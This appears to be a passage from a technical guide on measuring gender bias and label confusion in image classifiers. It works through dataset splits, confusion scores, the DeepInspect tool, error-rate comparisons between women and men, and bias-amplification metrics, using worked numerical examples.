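| Consent | Open license from the photographer | License from a photo provider | Informed consent from the people pictured, who can withdraw it |
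| Object labels | Hundreds of categories, including handbags | Mainly jobs and activities | Mainly body parts, clothing and accessories |

MIAP is the closest substitute for COCO in the handbag case, because it combines a gender label for each person with a long list of objects. Its object labels come from Open Images, which doesn't check every category in every picture, so a missing "handbag" label is not evidence that there is no handbag. A tester should count false positives only in pictures where annotators confirmed that the object was absent.

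MIAP also labels age separately from gender, which allows a rough test of whether a classifier confuses "girl" with "woman". The tester can compare people whom annotators saw as young and feminine with those they saw as older and feminine. But the labels still depend on how old somebody looks. If annotators and the model both mistake a small woman of 25 for a girl, the test won't detect the error. FACET is less suitable because its youngest group extends to about 25, which mixes girls with young women.

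FHIBE can be used to measure how often a model mislabels women as girls, because everyone in it is an adult whose real age is on record. It can't be used to measure how often a model mislabels girls as women, because it contains no girls. Children are missing partly for ethical reasons, since they can't give informed consent in the way adults can.

FHIBE is also the only one of the three that can be used to test for misgendering, because its labels come from asking the participants rather than guessing. Asking people limited its size, and with fewer than 2,000 participants it has much less variety than COCO. The participants also knew that they were contributing to a dataset, so their pictures may differ from the cluttered everyday scenes in which models wrongly predict handbags.

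### What to report about a split

Two researchers can both say that they used "COCO with gender labels" and have different pictures, people and objects in mind. A description that lets others rebuild the split and judge its errors would include the following:

- The COCO release and the identification numbers of the pictures in each part. The 2017 release moved most of the 2014 validation pictures into the training set, so a model trained on one release and tested on the other may already have seen the test pictures.
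- The full list of gender words, with its treatment of "girl", "boy", "child" and pronouns. The search should match whole words, because "woman" contains "man" and "female" contains "male".
- The number of captions that must mention a gender, and what happens if they disagree.
- The treatment of mixed groups, of people without a gender word and of the "person" label.
- The number of women and men in the training, validation and test sets, checked against the total.
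- The rule for keeping objects, including whether the minimum applies to each gender or to both together, and the objects that remain.
- For each object in the test, the number of pictures of women and of men with and without it.
- Who supplied the gender labels, what they were asked, and how often two people gave the same answer.
- The results of a manual check of some of the model's apparent errors, with the share that turned out to be mistakes in the labels.

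## Measuring how often two labels are confused

Once the test pictures have labels, a tester can summarize the mistakes between two labels in one number. In 2020, Tian and colleagues defined one such number for single-label classifiers and another for multi-label classifiers. Zhong and colleagues used them for the girl and handbag cases. Each number is easy to misread because it is the average of two error rates.

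### Girl and woman

Type 1 confusion is for single-label classifiers. For two labels x and y, the formula is:

type 1 confusion (x, y) = ½ × [P(x | y) + P(y | x)]

P(x | y) is the share of images of y that the model labels x. For CIFAR-100, P(girl | woman) is the share of images of women that the model labels "girl", and P(woman | girl) is the share of images of girls that it labels "woman". Both are cells in the confusion matrix.

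The score of 0.155 for the network of Zhong and colleagues came from 31 mistakes in 200 images, but it doesn't show how those 31 divide between women and girls. These two invented models would get the same score:

| | Women labeled "girl" | Girls labeled "woman" | Type 1 confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 21 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.155 |
| Model B | 10 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 0.155 |

Model A applies the label "girl" to about twice as many women as Model B does, which is belittling. Model B is worse for a filter that protects pictures of children, because it gives an adult label to about twice as many girls. The average of the two error rates is good enough for ranking thousands of label pairs by how often the model confuses them, but anyone choosing between A and B needs both rates.

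The two rates can also move in opposite directions when a developer changes a model. After one attempted repair by Zhong and colleagues, a network no longer labeled any dogs as cats, but it labeled cats as dogs more often than before.

The score leaves out mistakes that involve a third label. Suppose a developer retrains model A, and it now labels 10 of the 21 women it used to label "girl" as "boy". Its score falls from 0.155 to 0.105, although it mislabels as many women as before. A tester can catch this by also reporting the share of women and the share of girls that the model labels correctly.

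### Handbag and woman

Type 2 confusion is for multi-label classifiers, and its formula looks similar:

type 2 confusion (x, y) = ½ × [P(x and y | x) + P(x and y | y)]

Here "x and y" means that the model reports both labels. It is less clear which pictures "given x" covers. Tian and colleagues describe the error as reporting both objects in a picture that contains only one, but "given x" would normally cover every picture that contains x, including those that also contain y. They also describe the score as the probability that the model predicts a mouse while predicting a keyboard, and vice versa, which doesn't involve the true labels. Zhong and colleagues repeat the formula with the same mix of explanations.

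The choice matters a good deal. In the earlier invented example, a model ran on 1,000 pictures of women, detected 150 of the 200 real handbags and falsely detected 80 others. We assume here that it also detected the woman in every picture.

| Pictures of women that count | Pictures with both labels reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those without a handbag | 80 of 800 | 10% |
| All of them, but only false handbags count as errors | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
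| All of them, and every reported handbag counts | 230 of 1,000 | 23% |

The 23% can't be an error rate, because a perfect model would score 20% just by finding the 200 real handbags. The explanation based only on predictions has the same flaw. Of the other two, 10% better fits Tian and colleagues' stated aim of measuring the probability of detecting two objects when only one is present. So it makes most sense to calculate type 2 confusion using only pictures that contain exactly one of the two objects. The published scores may follow a different rule, though. Zhong and colleagues have released their code, and anyone who wants to compare a new model with their results should take the counting rule from there.

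Suppose a different model runs on 2,000 pictures of women without handbags and reports a handbag along with the woman in 40 of them. On 100 pictures of handbags without women, it reports a woman along with the handbag in 6. The rates are 2% and 6%, so type 2 confusion is their average, 0.04. If the tester pooled all the pictures, the rate would be 46 out of 2,100, or about 0.022.

Both figures are correct. The pooled rate measures how often the error occurs in this set of pictures, most of which show women. The average gives both directions equal weight, so each handbag picture counts 20 times as much as each picture of a woman. Mislabelling one more handbag as a woman would raise the average by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.025 points for mislabelling one more woman as a handbag.

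The invented 0.04 is almost the same as the 0.0402 that Zhong and colleagues measured, but their network may not have made its mistakes in the same proportions. Their score shows only that the two rates add up to 8.04%. The network might have reported handbags for about 8% of the women who had none and never reported a woman who wasn't there. It might equally have done the reverse, in which case the complaint about women and handbags would not apply. The published score is therefore consistent with any false handbag rate from zero to about 8%.

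The real rate is probably well below the ceiling. Models tend to add a common object to a picture of a rarer one more often than the other way round, and COCO has far more people than handbags. For example, *Repairing Confusion and Bias Errors for DNN-Based Image Classifiers* (Tian, 2020) reports a one-way rate of 0.5146 from bus to person. Zhong and colleagues, using a different model, got a two-way average of 0.2381 for the same pair. If a model adds people to half the pictures of buses but almost never adds buses to pictures of people, its two-way average will be about a quarter, which is half the rate of the common mistake.

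Type 2 confusion also ignores missed objects. A model that never reports a handbag gets a perfect 0 for handbag and woman, and so does one that reports a handbag only when it doesn't also report a woman. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, which is about training classifiers to recognize objects outside their usual surroundings, sets two better goals. The classifier should recognize each of two objects when it appears without the other, and it shouldn't get worse when they appear together. A tester can check the second goal by reporting how many of the handbags pictured with women the model finds.

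### How the threshold changes the score

Type 1 confusion doesn't depend on a decision threshold. Type 2 confusion does, and since it requires the model to report both labels, either label's score can decide whether an error counts. Here are two invented pictures of women without handbags:

| | Score for "woman" | Score for "handbag" | Reported at 0.5 | Reported at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 0.70 | 0.55 | Woman, handbag | Woman |
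| Second picture | 0.55 | 0.70 | Woman, handbag | Handbag |

Both pictures count as confusion errors at a threshold of 0.5, but neither does at 0.6. Raising the threshold corrects the model's answer for the first picture but makes its answer for the second worse, because the model still wrongly predicts a handbag and now also misses the woman. A tester who looked only at type 2 confusion would count both errors as corrected.

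The plain false positive rate for handbags avoids this problem because it counts the false handbag in the second picture whether or not the model also detects the woman. But it still depends on the threshold for "handbag".

Models are hard to compare even if they all use a threshold of 0.5. One model may often give scores above 0.5 while another rarely does, and the second will look less confused simply because it reports fewer labels. A fairer comparison sets each model's threshold so that both find the same share of real handbags, say 70%, and then compares how often each reports a handbag that isn't there.

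### How many pictures are enough

With 100 images per class, the girl and woman scores are fairly rough. If model A's 21 and 10 mistakes came from a random sample of pictures, the 95% margin of error on its score of 0.155 would be about 5 percentage points. The difference between its two error rates is 11 points, with a margin of about 10, which is weak evidence that the model mislabels women more often than girls.

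A less obvious problem in the handbag example is that the two error rates are not equally precise. The rate of false handbags comes from 2,000 pictures and has a 95% range of about 1.5% to 2.7%. The rate of false women comes from only 100 pictures, so its range is wider, about 3% to 12%. Because the average gives the two rates equal weight, its range is roughly 2% to 6%. To narrow that range, the tester needs more pictures of handbags without women, since another 2,000 pictures of women would hardly help.

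Training adds more variation. Zhong and colleagues gave their trained CIFAR-100 network further ordinary training in five separate runs, without attempting a repair. The score for girl and woman averaged 0.143 and varied by about 0.018 between runs. All five runs started from the same trained network, so networks trained from scratch would probably differ more. A drop of 0.01 or 0.02 after a repair could easily be due to chance.

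The choice of pair can also inflate the score. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 possible pairs of labels, and Zhong and colleagues chose girl and woman because they were the most confused pair. The highest of thousands of noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so 0.155 is probably a little too high. Fröhlich and colleagues found the same confusion in a different network, so the confusion itself isn't a fluke. A tester who searches for the most confused pair should measure it again on new pictures before reporting a rate.

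### Searching for confused pairs without true labels

All these scores require labeled test pictures. Tian and colleagues also built DeepInspect, a tool for people who have no labels. They intended it for customers who receive a finished model and want to test it on their own pictures before using it. The tool needs access to the network's internal values, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only predicted labels.

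DeepInspect works on the idea that a network will mix up two labels if it processes their pictures in nearly the same way. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the pictures and group them by the labels it predicts. Every picture in which the model reports a woman goes into the "woman" group, even if the model is wrong. With a multi-label classifier, one picture can be in several groups.
2. For each group, record the share of its pictures that activate each neuron, meaning each of the small units that make up the network. A neuron counts as active if its output is above 0.5. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 neurons by this count, so each label ends up with a list, or vector, of 26,560 shares.
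3. Calculate the distance between the vectors of every two labels.
4. Flag the pairs that are unusually close together. The standard cutoff is one standard deviation below the average distance. A stricter option is to flag only the closest 1% of pairs.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions:

distance (a, b) = √ Σ [P(neuron i active | a) − P(neuron i active | b)]²

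The sum runs over all the neurons. A network with just three shows how it works. The shares here are invented.

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Girl | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Woman and girl differ by 0.1 on two neurons, so the distance between them is √(0.01 + 0 + 0.01), or 0.14. The distance between woman and bus is √(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.49), or 1.14. DeepInspect would be much more likely to flag woman and girl than woman and bus.

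To check whether the flagged pairs were really confused, Tian and colleagues used datasets with true labels. They counted a pair as confused if its type 1 or type 2 score was more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs. In the gender version of COCO, which has 81 labels and 3,240 pairs, about 168 pairs met this threshold. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were confused, and recall is the share of confused pairs that DeepInspect flagged. The last column shows results for a simpler method, which compares the weights that the network's final layer uses for each label and needs no pictures.

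| Dataset and cutoff | Pairs flagged by DeepInspect | Precision | Recall | Precision of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO gender, one standard deviation | 425 | 0.327 | 0.827 | 0.248 |
| COCO gender, closest 1% | 32 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100, one standard deviation | 790 | 0.261 | 0.718 | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-100, closest 1% | 49 | 0.796 | 0.136 | 0.449 |
| ImageNet, one standard deviation | 73,971 | 0.054 | 0.617 | 0.049 |
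| ImageNet, closest 1% | 4,995 | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.319 |

On COCO gender, DeepInspect's standard cutoff finds most of the confused pairs, but two out of three pairs it flags are not confused. With the strict cutoff, every pair it flags is confused, but it misses four out of five confused pairs. This perfect precision is only a small improvement over the simpler method, which was correct on 30 of the 32 pairs it flagged. DeepInspect has a much clearer advantage on CIFAR-100.

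The method performed poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels and almost half a million pairs. At the standard cutoff, about 19 out of 20 flags were false, and the simpler method did better among the closest 1% of pairs. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to ImageNet's complexity, which they think makes the network's internal representation of each class less accurate.

The cutoff for a "confused" pair is relative, so these results don't show how bad the confusion was. As long as pairs differ, some will usually be more than one standard deviation above the average, even in a model that hardly ever makes a mistake.

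A deeper problem with the multi-label results is that labels which often appear together will look close even in a model that makes no errors. A picture in which the model reports both a woman and a handbag goes into both groups and pulls their vectors together, even if both objects are really there. This fits Tian and colleagues' results on COCO, where the distance between two labels matched how often they appeared together in the training data with a rank correlation of 0.96 (ignoring the sign, where 1 is a perfect match). The distance matched the measured confusion scores less closely, with a correlation of 0.55.

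Tian and colleagues take the 0.96 as a sign that DeepInspect works, since it shows that the tool separates labels that seldom appear together. They also found exceptions, such as toilet and sink, which often appear in the same picture. DeepInspect still separated them, apparently because each also appears alone often enough. Even so, if DeepInspect flagged handbag and woman, part of the reason could be that women carry handbags.

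The results also depend on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. They were stable for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.75, but at 0.25 the standard cutoff found only 36 of the 178 confused pairs in ordinary COCO, compared with 138 at 0.5. So many neurons were active at 0.25 that the labels became hard to tell apart.

### When a confusion matrix is enough

A tester who has true labels and wants to check a particular pair doesn't need DeepInspect. For girl and woman, two cells of the confusion matrix give the error rate in each direction, while DeepInspect's distance is the same in both directions and can't show which label replaces which. Sorting the cells outside the diagonal also finds the most confused pairs without examining the network's internals. Newer work still starts from the matrix; Fröhlich and colleagues, for example, analyze it as a network of labels.

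A multi-label classifier has no single matrix of this kind, so the tester needs two small tables for handbag and woman. One counts real and reported handbags in pictures of women, like the earlier table, and the other counts real and reported women in pictures of handbags. Together with a count of how often the model reports both labels, these tables contain everything in the type 2 score, plus the missed objects that the score leaves out.

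DeepInspect is most useful when the list of labels is long, nobody knows which pairs to worry about and labeling is expensive. Someone still has to label pictures to confirm what it finds. At 100 pictures for each direction, checking the 32 closest pairs in COCO gender would take up to 6,400 pictures, and checking all 425 flagged at the standard cutoff would take up to 85,000. For a list as long as ImageNet's, comparing final-layer weights is a sensible first step because it takes less work and its top 1% contained more real errors.

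## Comparing error rates for women and men

A model can treat women and men differently in two ways. An object in the picture may affect which gender the model reports, as when it labels a woman on skis "man". The model may also report different objects depending on the person's gender, as when it labels a nonexistent handbag in a picture of a woman but not in a similar picture of a man.

| Question | Mistake to count | Pictures | Compare with |
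|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object change the predicted gender? | The model reports a man instead of a woman | Women with skis | Women without skis |
| Does gender change the predicted object? | The model reports a false handbag | Women without a handbag | Men without a handbag |
| Does gender change the predicted object? | The model misses a real handbag | Women with a handbag | Men with a handbag |

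The first row is P(predicted man | woman, skis) − P(predicted man | woman, no skis). The second row is P(predicted handbag | woman, no handbag) − P(predicted handbag | man, no handbag).

The first comparison needs care because skiers wear helmets and goggles, which hide their faces. A model that outputs "man" whenever the face is hidden would make more mistakes on women with skis even if the skis had no influence. Women without skis whose faces are just as hidden would be a better comparison group.

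### The handbag comparison

Here are invented results for a test on pictures of women and men with and without handbags. The 95% confidence intervals show how far off each figure could be because of chance in which pictures were chosen.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real handbags found | 350 of 500 | 45 of 100 | |
| Rate | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 95% interval | 66% to 74% | 35% to 55% | 14.5 to 35.5 points |
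| False handbags reported | 120 of 6,000 | 75 of 15,000 | |
| Rate | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval | 1.6% to 2.4% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 1.1 to 1.9 points |

The model detects more of women's handbags than men's, but it also reports more nonexistent handbags for women. If it were simply better at detecting women's handbags, it would detect more of them and report fewer nonexistent ones. So it seems more likely to report a handbag when the person is a woman, whether or not there is one.

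Neither gap is likely to be chance, but the first is much less certain. The margin of error for a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ pictures, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For real handbags, the pictures of women contribute 0.00042 to the sum under the square root and the pictures of men contribute 0.00248, which gives a margin of 10.5 points. About 85% of the uncertainty comes from the 100 pictures of men. Adding more pictures of women could not reduce the margin below 9.8 points, while adding 400 pictures of men with handbags would reduce it to 5.9. A test set a quarter of the size would have only 25 men with handbags, and the gap could then be anywhere from 4 to 46 points.

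The interval doesn't account for mistakes in the labels. Suppose a tester looks at the 55 handbags the model missed in pictures of men and finds that 20 aren't handbags. The model has then found 45 of 80 actual handbags, or 56%, and the gap shrinks to 14 points, just outside the interval. Checking 55 pictures by hand takes less than an hour and would matter more here than any of the statistics.

Repeating the comparison for many objects will also produce some false alarms. Among 60 objects with no real gap, about three would show a statistically significant gap at the 95% level by chance.

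As in the earlier example, precision would be misleading. It is 74% for women and 38% for men, but if handbags were as common in the pictures of men as in the pictures of women, the same model's precision for men would be 88%. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023), Hall, Chern and colleagues therefore recommend comparing true and false positive rates, or giving both groups the same proportion of pictures with the object. They found that average precision has the same flaw. They also warn against averaging over objects, since a model that misses neckties on women and handbags on men can appear to work equally well for both.

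### Other differences between the pictures

Even a real gap in error rates may not come from gender. For example, women's handbags may be larger in the picture, or photographers may photograph them from closer up. In Hall and colleagues' study, the label "base" in one dataset often meant a baseball base in pictures of men and the bottom of an object in pictures of women. A model that had learned only one of these meanings would show a gender gap for "base" without responding to gender.

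In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) measured how much pictures of women and men differ. They trained a small network to predict gender from only a list of the objects detected in a COCO picture, and it was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another network, given the picture with the person blacked out, was right 61% of the time.

They then altered the pictures slightly and measured gender bias again. They asked vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words, questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Bias was the difference in how often a model answered "yes" for men and for women. Masking a tenth of the objects changed this difference by an average of 20% for one model, LLaVA-OneVision. Weak blurring of the background changed it by 166% on the COCO pictures. These are relative changes, so a small gap can change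 by a large percentage and still be small. The questions were about character rather than objects such as handbags, but the same check would work for handbags. If the gap between women and men mostly disappears when the tester blurs the background, the background was probably causing it.

### How often models get gender wrong

The best-known measurements of gender errors on COCO come from image captioning. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a standard captioning model on the gender split and counted the captions that called a woman a man or a man a woman. The error rate was 12.8% on the normal test set, which has far more men than women, and 19.3% on a balanced set of 500 women and 500 men.

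It would be easy to conclude that the balanced set was harder. The results for each gender on the normal set suggest otherwise:

| Caption | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gender | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Wrong gender | 34.1% | 4.2% |
| No gender word | 19.6% | 20.7% |

The average of 34.1% and 4.2% is 19.2%, almost exactly the error rate on the balanced set. The model did about as badly on women in both tests, but this was harder to see in the overall error rate on the normal test set because that set contained fewer women.

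The same problem affects the study's figures for individual objects. The model got gender wrong in 30% of pictures with umbrellas and 28% of those with kitchens, but in only 7% of those with snowboards and 2% of those with ties. But snowboards and ties appear mostly with men. If 93 of 100 snowboarders were men and the model called all 100 men, its error rate would be only 7% even though it got every woman wrong. The snowboard figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model misclassified female snowboarders.

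Burns and colleagues found better evidence that the surroundings affected the model's choice of gender. They covered one small patch of a picture at a time to find which patch mattered most to the word "man" or "woman". That patch was on a person in only 43% of the balanced pictures, compared with 21% for a patch picked at random.

They also trained a new version called Equalizer, with two extra penalties. One applied when the model gave one gender a higher probability than the other although the person was masked out, and the other applied when it gave both similar probabilities although the person was visible. The share of women it called men fell to 13.0%, while the share of men it called women hardly changed, at 4.6%. But the share of men it described with the correct word also fell, from 75% to 59%, because it wrote neutral words such as "person" more often, which the wrong-gender rates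 don't count as errors.

### A gender classifier that sees only the person

Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, tried to remove the influence of the surroundings by cropping each COCO picture to the box around the person. A ResNet-50 then sorted the crops into three classes: man, woman and gender-neutral. The results on the test set were:

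| Label from the captions | Called a man | Called a woman | Called gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man (599) | 513 | 37 | 49 |
| Woman (311) | 36 | 259 | 16 |
| Gender-neutral (133) | 48 | 22 | 63 |

The classifier mislabeled 36 women as men (11.6%) and 37 men as women (6.2%). The counts are similar but the rates differ because the test set has nearly twice as many men. The 5.4-point gap has a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points, so it is fairly clear that the error rate is higher for women, but not by how much.

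For comparison, Bhargava read the gender from the captions of an existing captioning model, which uses the whole picture. That model mislabeled 24% of the women as men and 4% of the men as women. Cropping therefore seems to reduce errors on women a good deal, though the two models were also trained differently. The classifier's training, for instance, gave three times as much weight to errors on women as to errors on men.

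The gap remains after cropping the image and even after deleting the rest of the background. When the classifier was given only the area inside the outline of the person's body, it labeled 15% of the women as men and 6% of the men as women. So a model can misclassify women more often than men even with hardly any surroundings in the image. Because a general gap like this isn't evidence that skis or handbags changed the predicted gender, this section first compares women with skis to women without them.

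The gender-neutral class is for people whose gender isn't visible, such as a distant surfer. A picture went into this class if at least four of its five caption writers had used a word like "person". The classifier labelled fewer than half of these pictures as neutral, and when it assigned a gender, it chose "man" about twice as often as "woman". Some of those guesses may have been right, so the difference doesn't necessarily show a bias towards men. The neutral class may contain more men than women, because caption writers use neutral words more readily for men. Among pictures of one person where at least four captions named the same gender and none named the other, 39% of the pictures of men had one neutral caption, compared with 31% of the pictures of women.

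People make the same kind of mistake as the classifier. In COCO's training data, Bhargava found 77 pictures in which four captions called the person a woman and one a man, and 47 with the opposite pattern. Because the data contain many more men, these counts mean that, if the majority was right each time, caption writers mistook women for men at nearly three times the rate at which they mistook men for women.

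### Confusion disparity

Tian and colleagues put the comparison between two groups into a single number, confusion disparity. For two related labels a and b and a third label c, it is:

confusion disparity (a, b, c) = |error (a, c) − error (b, c)|

The error is type 1 confusion for a single-label classifier and type 2 confusion for a multi-label one. For woman, man and skis, Zhong and colleagues measured a gap of 0.2521 on their COCO network before any repair. The gap was stable after further ordinary training, averaging 0.250 over five runs and varying by about 0.015.

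Zhong and colleagues introduce the score by noting that an unbiased model should classify women and men equally well when skis are present. The score doesn't measure quite that, because type 2 confusion is itself an average of two rates. Four rates go into the result:

| | False skis | False person |
|---|---|---|
| Man and skis | Skis reported beside a man who has none | A man reported beside skis when no man is there |
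| Woman and skis | Skis reported beside a woman who has none | A woman reported beside skis when no woman is there |

If the model labels a woman on skis as a man, the error counts towards only one of these rates, the rate of false "man" labels. That rate may also include pictures of skis leaning against a wall and of skiers whose captions don't mention gender, depending on how the split treats them.

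Suppose 100 pictures have skis and no "man" label. Of these, 40 show women and 60 show people described only as "skier" in the captions. One model reports a man instead of a woman in 20 of the 40 pictures of women, and reports a man in 30 of the other 60. A second model does the same in 4 of the 40 and 46 of the 60. Both have a false-man rate of 50%, and if their other three rates are zero, both have a confusion disparity of 0.25. But the first model mislabels half of the women as men, and the second only a tenth. Many of the labels counted as errors for the second model could be correct, since some of the 60 skiers are presumably men.

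Still, a model with only low error rates couldn't produce a difference of 0.2521. For two averages to differ by 25 points, the larger must be at least 25%, so the two error rates it averages must add up to at least 50%. The published examples show women on skis labeled as men, which suggests that the larger average is the one for man and skis. If the network rarely reported skis that weren't there, it reported a man in about half of the skis pictures without a "man" label. A tester would have to count how many of those pictures showed women.

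### Searching for bias errors without true labels

DeepInspect, the tool that Tian and colleagues built to find confused pairs, also searches for bias errors. It uses the same distances d between labels, based on which neurons their pictures activate:

bias (a, b, c) = |d(c, a) − d(c, b)| ÷ [d(c, a) + d(c, b)]

If "skis" is at a distance of 0.8 from "man" and 1.2 from "woman", the bias is 0.4 ÷ 2.0, or 0.2. The tool averages this over the possible third labels, leaving out those that are far from both a and b, and flags the pairs with unusually high averages. To check the flags, Tian and colleagues counted a pair as truly biased if its average confusion disparity was more than one standard deviation above the mean. The results on COCO gender were:

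| Cutoff | Pairs flagged | Truly biased | Precision | Recall | Precision of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 543 | 218 | 0.401 | 0.568 | 0.315 |
| Top 1% | 33 | 17 | 0.515 | 0.044 | 0.394 |

The tool does better than picking pairs at random, which would give a precision of about 0.12, and better than the simpler method of comparing final-layer weights. But even with the strict cutoff, about half of its flags are wrong, whereas the same cutoff had produced no false flags with confused pairs.

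The 218 pairs can be any two of the 81 labels, and "man" and "woman" are only one of the 3,240 possible pairs, so the 218 pairs are not 218 cases of gender bias. To study gender, Tian and colleagues looked for the third labels on which "man" and "woman" differed most, and found the link between men and skis, snowboards and surfboards. Their three photographs of women whom the model labeled as men show that the mistake happens, but not how often.

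Another dataset, imSitu, labels activities and who or what takes part in them. In imSitu, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the model often labeled men with babies as women. Models can therefore mislabel the gender of men as well as women.

### Newer models

Measurements like the handbag table are hard to find for recent models. One of the closest comes from *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023), which tested CLIP and two systems built on it, Detic and LSeg, on 408 kinds of object in 25,215 pictures from the Visual Genome dataset. All three recognized many objects better in pictures of one gender, such as neckties in pictures of men, although the averages over all objects did not show this. For 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with Detic, the gap was above five points in the same direction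 on both Visual Genome and a second dataset, COCO.

But Hall and colleagues measured these gaps in average precision, which depends on how common an object is in each group. If more of the men wear neckties, the score for men is higher even when the model's true and false positive rates are the same for women and men. Agreement between the two datasets doesn't rule this out, since neckties are probably more common on men in both. It is unknown how many of the gaps would remain in a comparison like the handbag table.

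In a 2026 study, Xiang and colleagues had six fairly small vision-language models caption COCO pictures of 1,065 women and 1,065 men. The largest gap between the gender error rates for women and men was 1.7 percentage points, or 18 pictures, compared with 30 points for the 2018 captioning model. For four of the six models, the gap was two pictures or fewer. The new test was probably easier, since it used only pictures of a single person with an unambiguous gender label, but this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

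The gaps were much larger when the models had to choose a pronoun. For example, a model was shown a picture of a doctor with a patient and had to continue "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. In the caption test, each model's error counts for women and men differed by only one picture. A model that describes women and men equally well can therefore still be strongly biased when it has to guess.

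Xiang and colleagues also asked three of the models questions about pictures of women and men, which comes closer to testing whether gender affects image recognition. Phi-3.5-vision's error rate was 6.4 points higher for pictures of men. Harder questions about the men probably don't explain this gap, because the other two models had gaps of only 0.3 and 1.6 points on the same questions.

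## Measuring whether the model exaggerates the data's associations

Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's predictions link gender and a label more strongly than its training data does. For example, if two thirds of the cooks in a training set are women, a classifier can learn to associate cooking with women from the data alone. If it then labels five in six cooks as women, it has amplified that association. Amplification is measured by comparing the model's predictions with its training data, rather than by comparing how the model treats women and men, as error rates do.

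### Counting which gender an object goes with

Zhao and colleagues proposed the first measure in 2017. It starts from a bias score for each object and gender:

bias score (object, gender) = pictures with the object and that gender ÷ pictures with the object and either gender

A score of 0.5 means the object appears equally often with women and men. The same formula works for activities. The score for cooking and women was 0.66 in imSitu's training data and 0.84 in the model's predictions for new pictures, an amplification of 0.18.

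To get one figure for a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues add up the changes for every object and gender with a training score above 0.5:

mean amplification = Σ (score in predictions − score in training data) ÷ number of objects

Comparing the model's predictions on new pictures with the training labels requires no true labels for the new pictures, but it assumes that they resemble the training pictures. If women make up a larger share of the people cooking in the new pictures than in the training set, even a perfect model will seem to amplify the association.

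On COCO, 86.6% of the objects leaned toward men in the training data. About two thirds of the objects showed amplification, and the mean across all objects was 0.036. For strongly skewed objects, those with a training score above 0.7, the mean was 0.081. In the model's predictions, keyboards and computer mice, which already leaned toward men, moved more than 0.1 further in that direction, while knives, forks and spoons moved further toward women. The 0.036 was measured on the development pictures, but the paper's results table gives 0.032 for those pictures and 0.040 for the test pictures, so a difference of a few thousandths between two models means little.

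### Why 0.5 is the wrong dividing line

In the split that Wang and colleagues made with the same procedure, men appear in 71% of the training pictures, so an object unrelated to gender would score about 0.71 for men. Suppose an object appears in 200 of 10,000 pictures, 130 of them of men. Its score for men is 0.65, so it counts as leaning toward men. But it appears in 1.8% of the pictures of men (130 of 7,100) and 2.4% of the pictures of women (70 of 2,900), so it is over-represented with women.

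This case is typical, since 0.65 is the average score of the objects that Zhao and colleagues found to lean toward men. Only 37.9% of COCO's objects had a score of at least 0.7, so at most about 38% lean toward men when measured against the base rate, rather than 86.6%.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reanalyzes the model's released predictions and finds that the threshold for counting an object as male can reverse a result. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the 2017 score treats ovens as male. That share dropped to 46% in the model's predictions. The model had exaggerated the link between ovens and women, but the score was −0.10, which looks like a reduction in bias.

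The score also rises if a model predicts "man" too often. This model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the test pictures, although only 71.2% showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the decision threshold so that the two percentages matched, mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Much of the original figure may therefore be due to the model predicting "man" too often overall, although an average near zero can also result from increases and decreases that cancel out.

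Another flaw is that equal exaggerations can get very different scores. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men have handbags. One model misses all ten of the men's handbags, and another reports a handbag for all 50 women. Each model's handbag rate is off by 20 percentage points for one gender. The first model scores 0.2 (40/40 − 40/50), but the second scores only 0.033 (50/60 − 40/50).

Finally, the score doesn't show what caused the change. The share of men among pictures with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men, or predicted "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the pictures of men, although 0.32% had one. But it predicted "man" for 78% of the pictures with keyboards, so the problem was in its gender predictions.

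### Measuring each direction separately

Wang and Russakovsky's own measure gives one value for the influence of gender on the predicted object and another for the influence of the object on the predicted gender. Both use the same formula:

directional amplification = Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)] ÷ number of gender–object pairs

The term y indicates whether the gender and the object are positively associated in the training data. It is 1 if P(gender and object) is greater than P(gender) × P(object), and 0 otherwise. The product is the share of pictures that would show both if the two were unrelated, so the comparison accounts for how common each one is. For men and ovens, the actual share is 0.0103 and the product is 0.0129, so y is 0.

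The term Δ is the change from the true labels to the predictions:

- From gender to object, Δ = P(predicted object | gender) − P(object | gender).
- From object to gender, Δ = P(predicted gender | object) − P(gender | object).

If y is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ. Reporting too few ovens for men therefore counts as amplification, just like reporting too many for women.

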